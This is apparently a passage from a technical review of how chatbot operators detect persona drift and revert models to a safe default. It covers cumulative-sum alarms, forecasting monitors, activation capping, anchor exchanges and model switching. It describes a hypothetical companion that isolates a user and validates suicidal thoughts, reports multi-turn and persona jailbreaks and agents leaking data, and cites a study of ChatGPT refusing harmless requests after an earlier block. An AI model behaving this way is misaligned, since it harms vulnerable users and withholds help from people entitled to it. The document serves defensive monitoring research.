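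Yan and colleagues measured this trade-off on multi-turn jailbreaks. Their detector converts each risk estimate into log-odds, so a risk of 50% scores 0 and a risk of 90% scores 2.2. It sets *k* to the average score in harmless conversations. With the cumulative sum, it warned 1.11 turns before the model complied and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without the sum, it warned 1.49 turns ahead but flagged 13.8%. The delay of 0.38 turns matters because the conversations averaged only about five turns.

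Another design gives older evidence less weight. *HRGuard* (2026), which screens conversations for relationship manipulation, uses a threshold of 5 for a single turn and 6 for a running total with a decay factor of 0.85. If the guard keeps 85% of the old total each turn and adds the new score, a steady score of 1 takes the total past 6 on the 15th turn. A steady score of 0.8 levels off at 5.3 and never triggers the guard, so slow drift could continue indefinitely. Nearby thresholds gave almost the same results in tests, but this is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the attackers' turns typically scored 13 to 15, far above any of the thresholds. Without an exemption for victims of manipulation, the guard wrongly blocked about 5% to 8% of them.

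### What a single conversation can reveal

These rules require a baseline for normal scores, but a conversation may change before there are enough turns to set one. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models keep track of information such as budgets and warehouse stock through 100-turn dialogues. The models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns but only about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. A detector that used the first 20 turns as its baseline would start monitoring after most of the decline had already happened.

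Measures that can be computed without knowing the right answer gave little warning. On GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while the similarity in wording between repeated replies to the same message rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between the repeated answers did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost. Şenol studied task accuracy rather than persona, but a companion that has settled into siding against a user's friends could sound just as steady. It is therefore safer to take Mara's baseline from other conversations that people have checked than from the opening of the current one.

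Şenol also derived a limit on what a single conversation can reveal. Suppose a judge marks each of Mara's replies as in character or not, and 80% normally pass. The detector watches the pass rate over the latest *W* replies and raises an alarm if it falls too low. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the pass rates before and after the change. The smallest drop it can reliably detect is

*δ* = (*z*₁₋α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*_β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ √(*mW*),

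where α is the false-alarm probability, β is the probability of detection, the *z* values come from the normal distribution, and *m* is the number of conversations pooled together. For a single conversation with *W* = 20, α = 5% and β = 80%, the drop is 0.24, so Mara's pass rate would have to fall to 56%. That allows for only one check. If the detector checks 67 times and keeps the same overall false-alarm rate, the drop has to be 0.38.

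Pooling 18 conversations lowers the two figures to 0.05 and 0.09. Pooling could show an operator that an update has made Mara worse in general, but it doesn't help the user who is talking to her now. A detector with graded scores may do better than this limit suggests, because a conversation can provide better evidence than a series of passes and fails.

Thresholds may not transfer between models either. In one of Şenol's later checks, a cumulative-sum detector for accuracy raised no alarms in 12 stable dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, but it raised 3 in 12 with Llama-3 70B at the same threshold. Even the GPT-4o-mini result is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no alarm in *n* harmless conversations, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 22% for 12 conversations. Mara's operator would need about 300 harmless conversations without an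 alarm to show that the rate is below 1%.

### Forecasting a violation

A switching rule can also act on a forecast. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) predicts when AI agents that use tools will leak data or break another safety rule. An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to someone outside the company, and each step might look acceptable on its own. The monitor sorts the agent's situation into five levels, from safe to violated, based on the data the agent has read, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It then uses how often earlier agents moved between levels to calculate the probability of a violation within the next few steps.

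An agent at the second level, "mild", has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step, a 74% chance of staying at that level and a 13% chance of moving to "elevated", where the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The probability of a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%, and within five steps it is 46%.

On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. It warned of violations an average of 3.7 steps ahead. A judge model that checked one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. The test was small, with 38 violations and 34 safe runs, so the 95% interval for the monitor's false-alarm rate is 5% to 27%. Violations also occurred in more than half the test runs. If only 1 run in 1,000 ended in a violation, fewer than 1% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

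Most of the monitor's success may come from knowing the type of task, which it receives in advance. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in all 100 communication tasks and 80 of 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of 157 technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task without watching the agent would do about as well as the monitor, catching 97% of the violations and flagging 12% of the safe runs.

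The approach also fits conversations poorly because it treats exposure to data as permanent. That makes sense for an agent that has read a file, but a chatbot that has drifted can return to its usual manner. Knowing the type of conversation could still help set a threshold for Mara, since models drift more in therapy-like conversations than in coding. But a lower threshold for emotional conversations would also cause more false alarms for users in distress.

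### Leaving safe mode

If the system enters and leaves safe mode at the same threshold, small fluctuations can make it switch back and forth. Suppose the threshold is 3 and successive scores are 2.9, 3.1, 2.8, 3.2, 2.9 and 3.1. The system switches five times, and the persona answering the user changes between Mara and the default Assistant with almost every message. If the system enters safe mode above 3 but leaves only below 1, it switches once and stays in safe mode.

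Engineers call this gap between the entry and exit thresholds hysteresis, and AI agents now use it too. *Eureka* (2026) uses it to stop a research system from switching back and forth between two ways of working when its estimates are noisy. In the *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), where higher scores are better, an agent enters the "Watch" state at 85 or below and leaves at 88 or above. It enters "Alert" below 70 and leaves at 73. Below 50, the system stops the agent until a person confirms it can resume. Three points may be enough for a steady score, but the gap has to be wider than the score's usual fluctuations. A minimum stay in safe mode, say ten turns, also prevents rapid switching.

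A cumulative sum can stay high long after the scores drop. If Mara's sum reaches 20 before the system switches to safe mode, and every later score is 0, the sum falls by 0.5 per turn and takes 39 turns to drop below 1. The builder should reset or cap the sum after an alarm and use a separate rule for leaving safe mode.

Deciding when to switch back is harder because, in safe mode, the detector has no replies from Mara to score. If the baseline is her assigned persona, the default Assistant's replies count as drift, and she may never return. If the baseline is the default Assistant, the score recovers immediately, and she may return while the user is still in danger. Neither score shows how Mara would behave if she came back. To find out, the operator could generate her next few replies in a hidden copy of the conversation and score those. It could also require that the user's recent messages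 contain no sign of crisis before switching back.

### Gubernaut

*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a controller meant to keep a model calm when users provoke, flatter or confuse it. The controller uses the user's messages to decide both when to intervene and when to stop. It does not measure persona drift, and it responds with a temporary instruction rather than a full safe mode. But it has explicit rules for starting and stopping, and Sharma published a record of how those rules failed.

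1. A small model rates the user's message for intensity *I*, from 0 to 1, and valence *v*, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).
2. The controller computes a drive, *P* = *I* · max(0, −*v*). A message with intensity 0.8 and valence −0.5 gives 0.4, while an equally intense friendly message gives 0.
3. It adds *gP* − *d* to a running level called arousal, where *g* sets how fast arousal rises and *d* how fast it falls.
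4. High arousal, or a single very hostile message, triggers an instruction to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility. The controller also makes the model's choice of words less random.
5. For a fixed number of turns afterwards, if the user's message isn't negative, the controller tells the model that the tension is over and it should engage afresh.

Arousal works much like a cumulative sum, with *d* in the role of *k*. Sharma does not disclose the constants, but if *g* were 0.5 and *d* were 0.05, four messages, each with a drive of 0.4, would raise arousal from 0 to 0.6, and three friendly messages would then lower it to 0.45.

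The first version had no valence term. A sincere apology after an attack was emotionally intense, so the controller treated it as continued pressure and raised arousal. Adding valence fixed that, and arousal returned to normal, but the model writing the replies stayed defensive because it had no signal that the episode was over. Sharma added the recovery message in step 5 to provide one. It then appeared in the middle of attacks, until a further change limited it to turns where the user's message wasn't negative. A hostile user who writes warmly can still get past that check.

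The second failure matters most for safe mode, because a builder could easily assume Mara is back to normal as soon as the controller's state recovers.

Sharma tested the final version on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, using scripted messages in place of real users. Each model also judged the replies from all four, giving 16 combinations of model and judge. The controlled version was calmer in 15 of them, significantly so in 13. On a five-point scale of reactivity, the improvement ranged from 1.12 to 1.80 points for Gemini but was at most 0.18 for GPT-5.5, which was already calm. In all four models, arousal fell once the user apologised. However, the formula guarantees this drop whenever the small model rates the apology as non-negative, so the result mainly tests that rating.

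Sharma hasn't yet compared the controller with a fixed instruction to stay calm, so it is unclear how much the controller contributes. Such an instruction might do fairly well, because a practice run met the test's criteria even though a software fault withheld the valence ratings and the controller never left its default state. Sharma attributes those results to the rest of the setup, including a calm default instruction and less random word choice.

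Gubernaut's formula would also need changing for Mara. If the small model gives despair a negative valence, the controller can't tell it from hostility. A user who hints at self-harm could then trigger an instruction to look past the message's emotional charge, which is close to the opposite of what the user needs.

### Alarms compared with a fixed schedule

A system can avoid the need for an alarm by correcting the persona at regular intervals. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports a direct comparison from September 2026, in which four models played students with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who told a simulated friend about their school day. The personas were simulated people, not companions serving real users, and the baseline was each student's behaviour at the start.

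The experiment used 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Some conversations received a correction on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Others received one whenever the score differed from the first rating by about 4.3 points or more, and a control group received none. The correction was either the full persona description or a two-sentence reminder, and it was visible to the model only for its next reply.

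Without corrections, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Both kinds of correction slowed the decline, but timing them with an alarm did not make the personas significantly more stable overall than using a fixed schedule (*p* = 0.77 after adjusting for multiple tests). The alarm also triggered more corrections, with a median of four for the full description and five for the reminder, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

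This is probably partly because nearly every conversation drifted. The control group lost an average of more than three points between ratings, so a threshold of 4.3 points was easy to cross. An alarm is useful when only a few conversations need help, but here almost all of them did. The alarm also had to wait until the drift was large, while the schedule could act earlier. The researchers limit their conclusion to this trigger and recommend that future tests give both methods the same number of corrections.

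Monitoring seemed more useful for deciding what to correct. In a fifth treatment, another model compared each item's latest rating with its first and wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had changed. From the second rating on, this cut the rate of decline by 87%, compared with 35–38% for the full description and 22–27% for the reminder. The result is promising but hard to interpret, because the instructions targeted the same 18 items that the judges scored. The researchers also tested this treatment only with the alarm, so they can't separate the effects of content and timing.

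The result probably doesn't apply to safe mode. Resending Mara's system prompt takes little compute and the user never sees it, so her operator could reasonably do it every few turns. Sending every user to the default Assistant on a schedule would ruin the service, so that switch still needs an alarm to trigger it.

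## Bringing the same conversation back to the default persona

After an alarm, an operator can continue the conversation with the same model. The user then loses nothing they have said, but the drifted turns also stay in the context. The operator can try to outweigh those turns by repeating the instructions or inserting a scripted exchange, or can replace them with a summary. An operator with access to the model's weights can also change its activations while it generates a reply.

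Repeating Mara's system prompt should restore Mara, whereas the anchor exchange and activation capping, in the forms researchers have tested, restore the default Assistant.

### Repeating the instructions

Repeating a simple rule works well for a single reply. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on more than 8,000 prompts, many of which combined a formatting rule with another task. The extra task lowered compliance with the rule by 2–21%. A reminder that emphasised the rule and repeated it at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100%. The reminder became unreliable when there were several rules at once, and one model followed all of them less than half the time. Mara's system prompt is closer to this harder case because it combines a manner of speech with several limits.

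The benefit can wear off in long conversations. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes SEQUOR, a benchmark in which models must follow for 50 turns constraints taken from real conversations. From the first turn to the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. Replacing a constraint partway through restored the initial accuracy, but accuracy then fell faster than before. Replacing a constraint isn't the same as repeating one, but the result suggests that a late correction may not last as long as the original instruction did.

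*Prompting Against Persona Drift* found relapse in its simulated students with ADHD, whose average symptom score fell as the persona faded. In the conversations with scheduled corrections, the score changed little across intervals that contained a correction, falling by 0.55 points with the short reminder and rising by 0.82 with the full persona description. Across intervals without a correction, it fell by 4.77 and 5.19 points, respectively. These intervals include the steep early decline before any correction, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Each correction stayed in the context for only one reply, so some relapse is unsurprising. Correcting five times instead of three made little difference to the overall decline.

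The short reminder only referred the model back to its system prompt. It clearly slowed the drift of students with severe symptoms but not of those with moderate ones, while the full description slowed it for both. The researchers suggest that a short reminder may be enough to restore a striking character but not a subtle one, but they didn't test this directly. If they are right, Mara's operator should resend the whole prompt.

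Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a simple model that helps explain relapse. They had open-weight models play customers with set goals in shopping and airline conversations. Their baseline was GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation history. They measured drift, *D*, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Drift tended to settle at a level instead of growing without limit, so they fitted the equation

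*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *bD*(*t*),

plus random noise. If *b* is negative, drift settles around −*a*/*b*.

Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is −0.5, so that drift settles at 20, and a reminder lowers it to 12. Drift then rises to 16, 18 and 19. The pull toward 20 stops drift from growing forever, but it also undoes a single correction. To keep drift down, the operator has to repeat the reminder or make a lasting change.

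When Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, drift dropped immediately for most models, though in some cases it later resumed. The estimated level at which drift settles fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. But with only two reminders in a short conversation, it is hard to tell whether that level fell or drift just dipped temporarily after each reminder.

### The anchor exchange

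Ding and colleagues tested a more elaborate correction, an anchor exchange, on their programming sessions, again by asking short questions in copies of each session. The exchange has two parts and consists of two user messages and two scripted replies, about 78 tokens in total.

1. The identity reminder states that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no experience of continuity between sessions and no "relational opinions about the user".
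2. The format demonstration asks for a single-line command with no introduction and gives one example, in which the request is to list the files in a folder and the reply is just the command "ls".

The reminder alone restored the Assistant's manner, but the models complied with the request for a bare command only about 30% of the time. The demonstration alone raised compliance to about 95% but did not reduce the drift in manner. Using the two together corrected both manner and compliance.

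Across the 23 models, the exchange raised nearly every score for manner close to the maximum of 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.83 after the real session, 1.47 after meaningless filler and 3.00 with the anchor exchange. Claude Opus 4.1, which had hardly drifted, went from 0.93 to 2.77. The exchange therefore made both models more reserved than their baseline without drift. This is partly because the questions ask about things such as the model's favourite programming language, and the reminder has just stated that the model has no preferences.

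Applying the exchange to every model would also change some that don't need it. In a September 2026 extension, Ding and colleagues measured average drift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 but only 0.01 for GPT-6.

To find out how much of the effect came from the content, they compared the anchor exchange with placebos on Claude Sonnet 5. The placebos had the same four-message structure but covered unrelated topics.

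| Text inserted | Average score for manner, 0–3 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor exchange | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the demonstration | 2.99 |

Exchanges unrelated to persona produced between a quarter and a half of the anchor's gain. Ding and colleagues conclude that part of the effect is a general reset that any structured reminder provides. The rest depends on the content, but the scripted exchange works no better than stating the same instructions twice, once before the session and once just before the question. It needs only one insertion, though, and about half as much text.

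In a separate test of four strict formats that the anchor exchange had never demonstrated, such as a table with exact columns, Sonnet 5 complied 82.1% of the time without any insertion, 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo and 90.2% with the anchor exchange. Reminding the model of its identity therefore made no clear difference to how well it followed these rules, compared with the placebo.

Ding and colleagues tracked the effect for up to 20 turns on Sonnet 4.5 and found no decline, although those turns were stock coding messages such as "run the tests". On Sonnet 5, they followed real sessions for about 100 messages. The manner score stayed near the maximum, while the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. But compliance with the four formats fell from 95.0% right after the anchor exchange to 85.4% at the later point, close to the level without the exchange. A detector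 that scored only manner would have missed this decline.

The text of the anchor exchange would suit Mara badly. A user who had confided in her all evening and then hinted at self-harm would get a reply from a companion that had just been reminded it has no opinion of them. Her operator could keep the structure but rewrite the content, so that the reminder states Mara's limits and the demonstration is a warm reply in which she encourages the user to call a friend. It would make sense to insert this exchange near the end of the conversation, because on all four Anthropic models tested, the anchor exchange worked better there than the identity reminder did in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points.

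It is uncertain whether the effect would last. The messages after the anchor exchange were scripted or recorded, so no user could object to the change. Mara's user might ask in the next message why she has become cold, and keep asking until the old replies return.

### Replacing earlier turns with a summary

When a coding session outgrows the model's context, the software often compacts it by replacing earlier turns with a summary. This removes most of the drifted text, but Ding and colleagues found that it did not meaningfully change the drift on average. Across 169 compactions in 42 of their 57 sessions, the average change was −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 that they had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. In the session they gave to many models, drift increased about as often as it decreased over the first five compactions on four Anthropic models.

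Compaction evidently doesn't reset drift reliably, but it may reduce it. The average drift across these sessions was about 0.165 points, so a margin of 0.08 is nearly half of that drift. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.074 to +0.019, which rules out a complete reset on average but is consistent with a substantial partial one.

One likely reason is that some models drift again quickly. Sonnet 4.5 shifted by 0.68 points after a single step of a session, so a short stretch of new work after the summary could be enough to cause drift again. The summary is also still about programming, and even text from unrelated sessions causes a similar shift. By the same reasoning, a summary of Mara's evening would still describe a lonely user and a devoted companion.

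The software in these sessions wrote summaries to save space. Mara's operator could instead have a separate model write one to correct the persona, keeping the user's news, the names of their friends and the hint of self-harm, but leaving out Mara's claims that nobody else understands. Such a summary might work better, but it would need careful checking, because if it recorded "the user's friends don't understand them" as a fact, it would carry the worst of the drift into the new context.

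### Capping the activations

The rest of the context can weaken the effect of any text added to it. Activation capping, which *The Assistant Axis* introduced, instead changes the numbers that the model computes from the context at each chosen layer.

1. Take the activations *h* for the current token and calculate their projection *h*·*v*, where *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of one.
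2. Compare the projection with a preset minimum, *τ*.
3. If the projection is below *τ*, add just enough of *v* to raise it to *τ*. Otherwise, leave the activations alone.

In one formula,

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0).

With *τ* = 5, a projection of 3 gives min(3 − 5, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and the projection becomes 5. A projection of 7 gives min(7 − 5, 0) = 0, so nothing changes. In two dimensions, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 0), the projection is 3, and capping moves *h* to (6.2, 1.6). At that layer, capping changes only the part of *h* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest of the activations intact.

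Capping acts on every token and combines the detector, decision rule and reversion, so it needs no separate alarm. It also makes false alarms less disruptive, because an unnecessary correction slightly changes some activations instead of abruptly replacing Mara. But the operator won't know that a conversation has drifted unless the software logs how often capping intervenes and by how much.

Anthropic says it chose capping because constantly pushing a model towards the Assistant could harm its abilities. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found severe harm from a related method, feature steering, which pushes activations towards chosen features. Steering a small Llama model towards an "educational" manner cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve. Steering it towards an "emotional" manner cut accuracy to 33.3%.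 The damage was smaller in a larger Llama model. The researchers attribute the damage mainly to the steering mechanism, not the choice of behaviour.

### Setting the minimum

*The Assistant Axis* chose *τ* using the projections of 912,000 replies recorded while mapping the personas. It tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful replies and preserving the models' abilities.

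The default Assistant's average projection was also close to the 25th percentile. This is surprisingly low, since the recordings contained far more role-play than ordinary Assistant replies and the Assistant lies near one end of the axis. A builder should therefore measure the Assistant's average on their own model instead of copying the percentile. If the minimum is close to that average, many ordinary Assistant replies will fall below it, so capping may intervene quite often even when nothing is wrong. Most of the changes should be small.

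Capping a single layer wasn't useful. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers checked the models' abilities on four benchmarks:

- IFEval, with 541 problems on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, with 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- GSM8k, with 1,000 mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, with 171 problems on emotional intelligence

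The researchers found no overall loss on four benchmarks at settings that cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, and a few settings slightly improved some scores. These results are encouraging but probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the best settings from many candidates. They also compared settings by adding up the changes across the benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. EQ-Bench is the most relevant of the four to a companion, but it is the smallest and doesn't test whether a character stays supportive over a long conversation.

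### The replayed conversations

The evidence closest to Mara's case comes from three conversations that went wrong. The researchers replayed the same user messages with capping switched on.

In the conversation about AI consciousness, the uncapped Qwen answered the family's worries by telling the user, "You're not losing touch with reality". The capped version spoke more cautiously about consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour. In the conversation with an isolated user, the uncapped Qwen promised exclusive companionship and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The capped version still offered emotional support but gently suggested connecting with other people.

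The third was the Llama conversation that Mara's resembles. With capping, Llama treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress instead of endorsing them. The researchers claim only that the original replies were clearly inappropriate, not that the capped replies were the best possible response to someone at risk.

These are large improvements, but three selected conversations can't show how often capping would fail. The replays also use fixed user messages, so the user never reacts to the new replies. A real user who got a more cautious answer might have calmed down, or might have argued.

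More importantly for safe mode, capping was active throughout each replay, so the context never filled up with drifted replies. The case studies therefore show that capping can prevent drift, but they don't test whether it can reverse it. If Mara's operator switched capping on only at turn 85, the context would already contain about 45 drifted turns. Capping might well help then too, but this is a harder test. The replays also can't show whether the model would drift again once the operator switched capping off.

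### Whether the default Assistant is safe

The default Assistant is a reasonable fallback for plainly harmful requests. In tests without a jailbreak, 0.5% to 4.5% of the three models' replies to such requests were harmful.

Emotional conversations, however, drew Qwen and Llama away from the Assistant in the first place. An uncapped Assistant therefore does not meet Simplex's requirements for a trusted controller, and an operator who restores it and lets the same conversation continue may soon need to restore it again.

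Strong emotion also triggered the theatrical replies that Danilov and colleagues saw from the default Assistant. An alarm in Mara's conversation is most likely to go off when emotions are strong, so the fallback may be least reliable when she needs it.

### What capping would do to Mara

Capping doesn't necessarily erase an assigned persona. In the insider-trading jailbreak, the capped Qwen still took on the role of information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Mara might likewise keep her name and backstory while becoming more careful.

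Her manner is more at risk. Suppose the Assistant's typical projection is 5 and Mara's is 2, because she is teasing and affectionate. A minimum of 5 would alter nearly everything she writes from the first turn, to correct a problem that begins at turn 40. The operator could instead base the minimum on Mara's own good conversations and set it at 1, for example. But the axis may not separate a kind companion from a possessive one. If her projection is 1.5 when she turns the user against their friends, capping would do nothing, because 1.5 is above the minimum.

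The formula works with any direction, including one built from Mara's supportive and isolating replies. Danilov and colleagues offer some support for this targeted approach. On Gemma 3 4B, they amplified individual features and found a few that brought back the full Assistant, which stepped out of the role to comment on it. Three of these worked even after the persona had replied. Other features gave a persona some of the Assistant's habits, such as repeatedly asking whether it could help, without removing the persona's identity.

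The second group seems better suited to Mara, but the operator would have to choose the habits carefully, because more of the Assistant's usual validation could make her drift worse.

### Manner and judgement

Reversion can restore the internal reading without restoring the behaviour. Ding and colleagues showed this by adding increasing amounts of the published Assistant Axis to the activations of Qwen 3 32B after it had read a long coding session. The projection moved steadily back towards the Assistant, but the judge's score for manner didn't recover and, if anything, got worse.

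The experiment is a useful check on the axis, but it doesn't replicate capping. Ding and colleagues added a fixed amount at one middle layer, while capping enforces a minimum at eight later layers. They compared only four strengths, including zero, and didn't separately check whether the stronger ones made the text less fluent. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat a healthy projection as proof that the reversion worked, especially when the intervention acts directly on that projection.

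Sounding like the default assistant again doesn't guarantee that the model's judgement has recovered, either. Ding and colleagues give their highest scores to a model that sounds like an assistant and disclaims personal preferences. Mara could do both at turn 86 and still agree that the user's friends don't care. The replayed conversations come closer to testing judgement because they show how the model responds to a person in danger, but there are too few of them to estimate a success rate.

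Mara's operator could test this by copying many simulated conversations at turn 85 and applying a different reversion to each copy. Clinicians who don't know which method produced which reply could then assess whether the next reply takes the hint of self-harm seriously and points the user to human help. The conversations should continue for at least 20 more turns, with the simulated user asking for the old Mara back, because existing tests of relapse don't include that pressure.

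## Switching models, ending chats and other fallbacks in public services

The corrections described so far keep the same model and the same conversation. An operator can also switch to another model, discard the conversation history, end the chat or bring in a person. Public chatbot services have tried versions of all four since 2023, usually because a user seemed distressed or a chat had run too long, rather than because a detector had measured drift from a persona.

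The fallbacks differ mainly in what they leave in place. Besides the context, many services keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that the software supplies to later chats.

| Fallback | Who replies next | Old context | Stored memory | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | A different model | Usually copied across whole | Usually still in use | Perhaps only a change of tone |
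| Length limit | The same model, in a new chat | Dropped | Stays unless someone clears it | A message that the chat is full |
| Fresh session | The same model | Dropped | Stays unless someone clears it | An empty chat |
| Ended chat | Nobody, in that chat | Closed to new messages | Stays unless someone clears it | A locked chat |
| Human handover | A person | Whatever the operator passes on | Whatever the operator passes on | A stranger |

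At turn 85, none of these fallbacks suits Mara's user very well. Another model would start with about 45 drifted turns in its context. A fresh session would remove those turns, but it would also remove the hint of self-harm, which matters most for the next reply.

### What a new model inherits

A language model keeps nothing between replies, so when an operator changes models, the software normally sends the new one the whole conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) measured how this affects the new model's writing. One model answered the first four turns of an eight-turn dialogue, and a second model answered the rest. A classifier that recognises models by their writing scored the second model's replies. On average, taking over the conversation raised the classifier's log-odds that the first model had written those replies by 6.52, which multiplies the odds by about 680. Six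 turns after the handover, the shift was still 6.24. It was only 1.48 when the conversation moved to an unrelated task.

The new model was imitating the style of the earlier turns. Masking the phrases that DeepSeek's replies shared with the history did not change the shift, but having another model restate the earlier turns in its own words removed much of it. This supports replacing the original turns of Mara's conversation with a corrected summary, as suggested earlier. However, two annotators found that 6–18% of the paraphrases lost important content, and a summary that omitted the hint of self-harm would be worse than none. Tian was also studying resellers who secretly substitute cheaper models, so the classifier measures whose writing a reply resembles, not whether the reply does harm.

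A new model can also adopt the previous model's conclusions. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) had models answer a series of questions about a passage and switched models partway through. The second model sometimes treated the first model's answers as settled and kept its own consistent with them, even though it could still check the passage. Mara's replacement would have no such source to check, because it would know about the user's friends only from what the user and Mara had written.

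The most direct evidence on switching models comes from *DelusionEval* (2026), which tested current models on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. In these spirals, a chatbot and its user reinforce each other's unfounded beliefs. The models still showed behaviours typical of such spirals, and several became more common as the researchers supplied more of the history. Switching to a newer model therefore doesn't by itself fix a conversation that has drifted.

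OpenAI made a switch of this kind for all its users in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Old conversations would reopen in the closest GPT-5 equivalent, according to release notes quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Anyone in the middle of a spiral with GPT-4o would have continued it with a new model and the old context.

### Memory that outlasts the chat

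Starting a new chat clears the old context but may not clear what the chatbot stored. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,600 tasks for personal agents that keep a profile of their user. It measures a failure in which the agent accepts a user's claim and saves it, then relies on that note in a later chat where it can't see the original conversation.

Memory can also make a claim seem more certain than it was. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems and five model families on synthetic conversations in which users expressed misconceptions about science, medicine and morals. Models with memory deferred to the user up to 40% more often than models with the conversation in context, probably because the software saved short snippets of what users said and left out the context that corrected them. Bensal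 and colleagues also propose three small changes to the memory system, which substantially reduced this deference without making the models worse at recalling facts.

Suppose Mara's software stores the memory "the user's friends don't understand them" at turn 70. The next evening, Mara starts a new chat with that memory loaded. If her detector uses the opening turns as its baseline, it will treat siding against the friends as normal. Her operator should therefore use a cumulative sum to estimate when the drift began, then review or delete every memory stored since.

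OpenAI has used stored notes for the opposite purpose. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which are kept for a limited time and used only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that on difficult test cases spread over several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors.

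A similar note would solve part of Mara's problem. A fresh session could start with the fact that the user hinted at self-harm, without the 45 turns of Mara agreeing that nobody else cares. But the summaries describe risk to the user, and OpenAI doesn't present them as a record of how the chatbot behaved.

A chatbot's caution can also persist within a conversation. In *The Violation State* (2026), ChatGPT refused harmless requests, such as one for a modern kitchen, after it had blocked an earlier request in the same thread. In 13 of 30 such threads it attributed the refusal to the earlier requests, and in four it suggested starting a new chat. A model's explanation for a refusal is weak evidence of the cause, but the refusals are a problem for any operator who wants users to be able to leave safe mode.

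### Time limits and closed chats

The simplest of these fallbacks was Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing chats in February 2023. Microsoft first allowed five turns per session, then six within days and 30 by that June. At the end of a session, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. A length limit needs no detector, but it interrupts every long conversation, including the good ones. A six-turn limit would have split Mara's evening into 17 separate chats, making it much harder for her to drift as she did but also to be a companion.

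A reminder is a gentler fallback. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced prompts to take a break during long sessions, and in the same announcement it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If the user ignores the prompt, the conversation continues with its context intact. Anthropic instead addresses reminders to the model. According to the system prompts it published for Claude in 2025, Claude may forget its instructions over a long conversation, so Anthropic's software may add reminders to the end of the user's message. This is the repetition of instructions described earlier, and it has the same weakness, since the drifted turns remain in the conversation.

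In August 2025, Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. It presented this mainly as a precaution for the model's welfare, in case that matters. The feature is meant for when a user persists with abusive requests after Claude has repeatedly tried to redirect them. The user can't continue the closed chat, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message to create a new branch. Anthropic told Claude not to end chats when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so this fallback is not meant for Mara's user at turn 85.

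Branching is still worth copying, because it would let a user keep the good part of a conversation and drop the rest. Mara's user, for example, could go back to turn 39 and continue from there. An operator could offer this after an alarm, with a note about anything important in the deleted turns.

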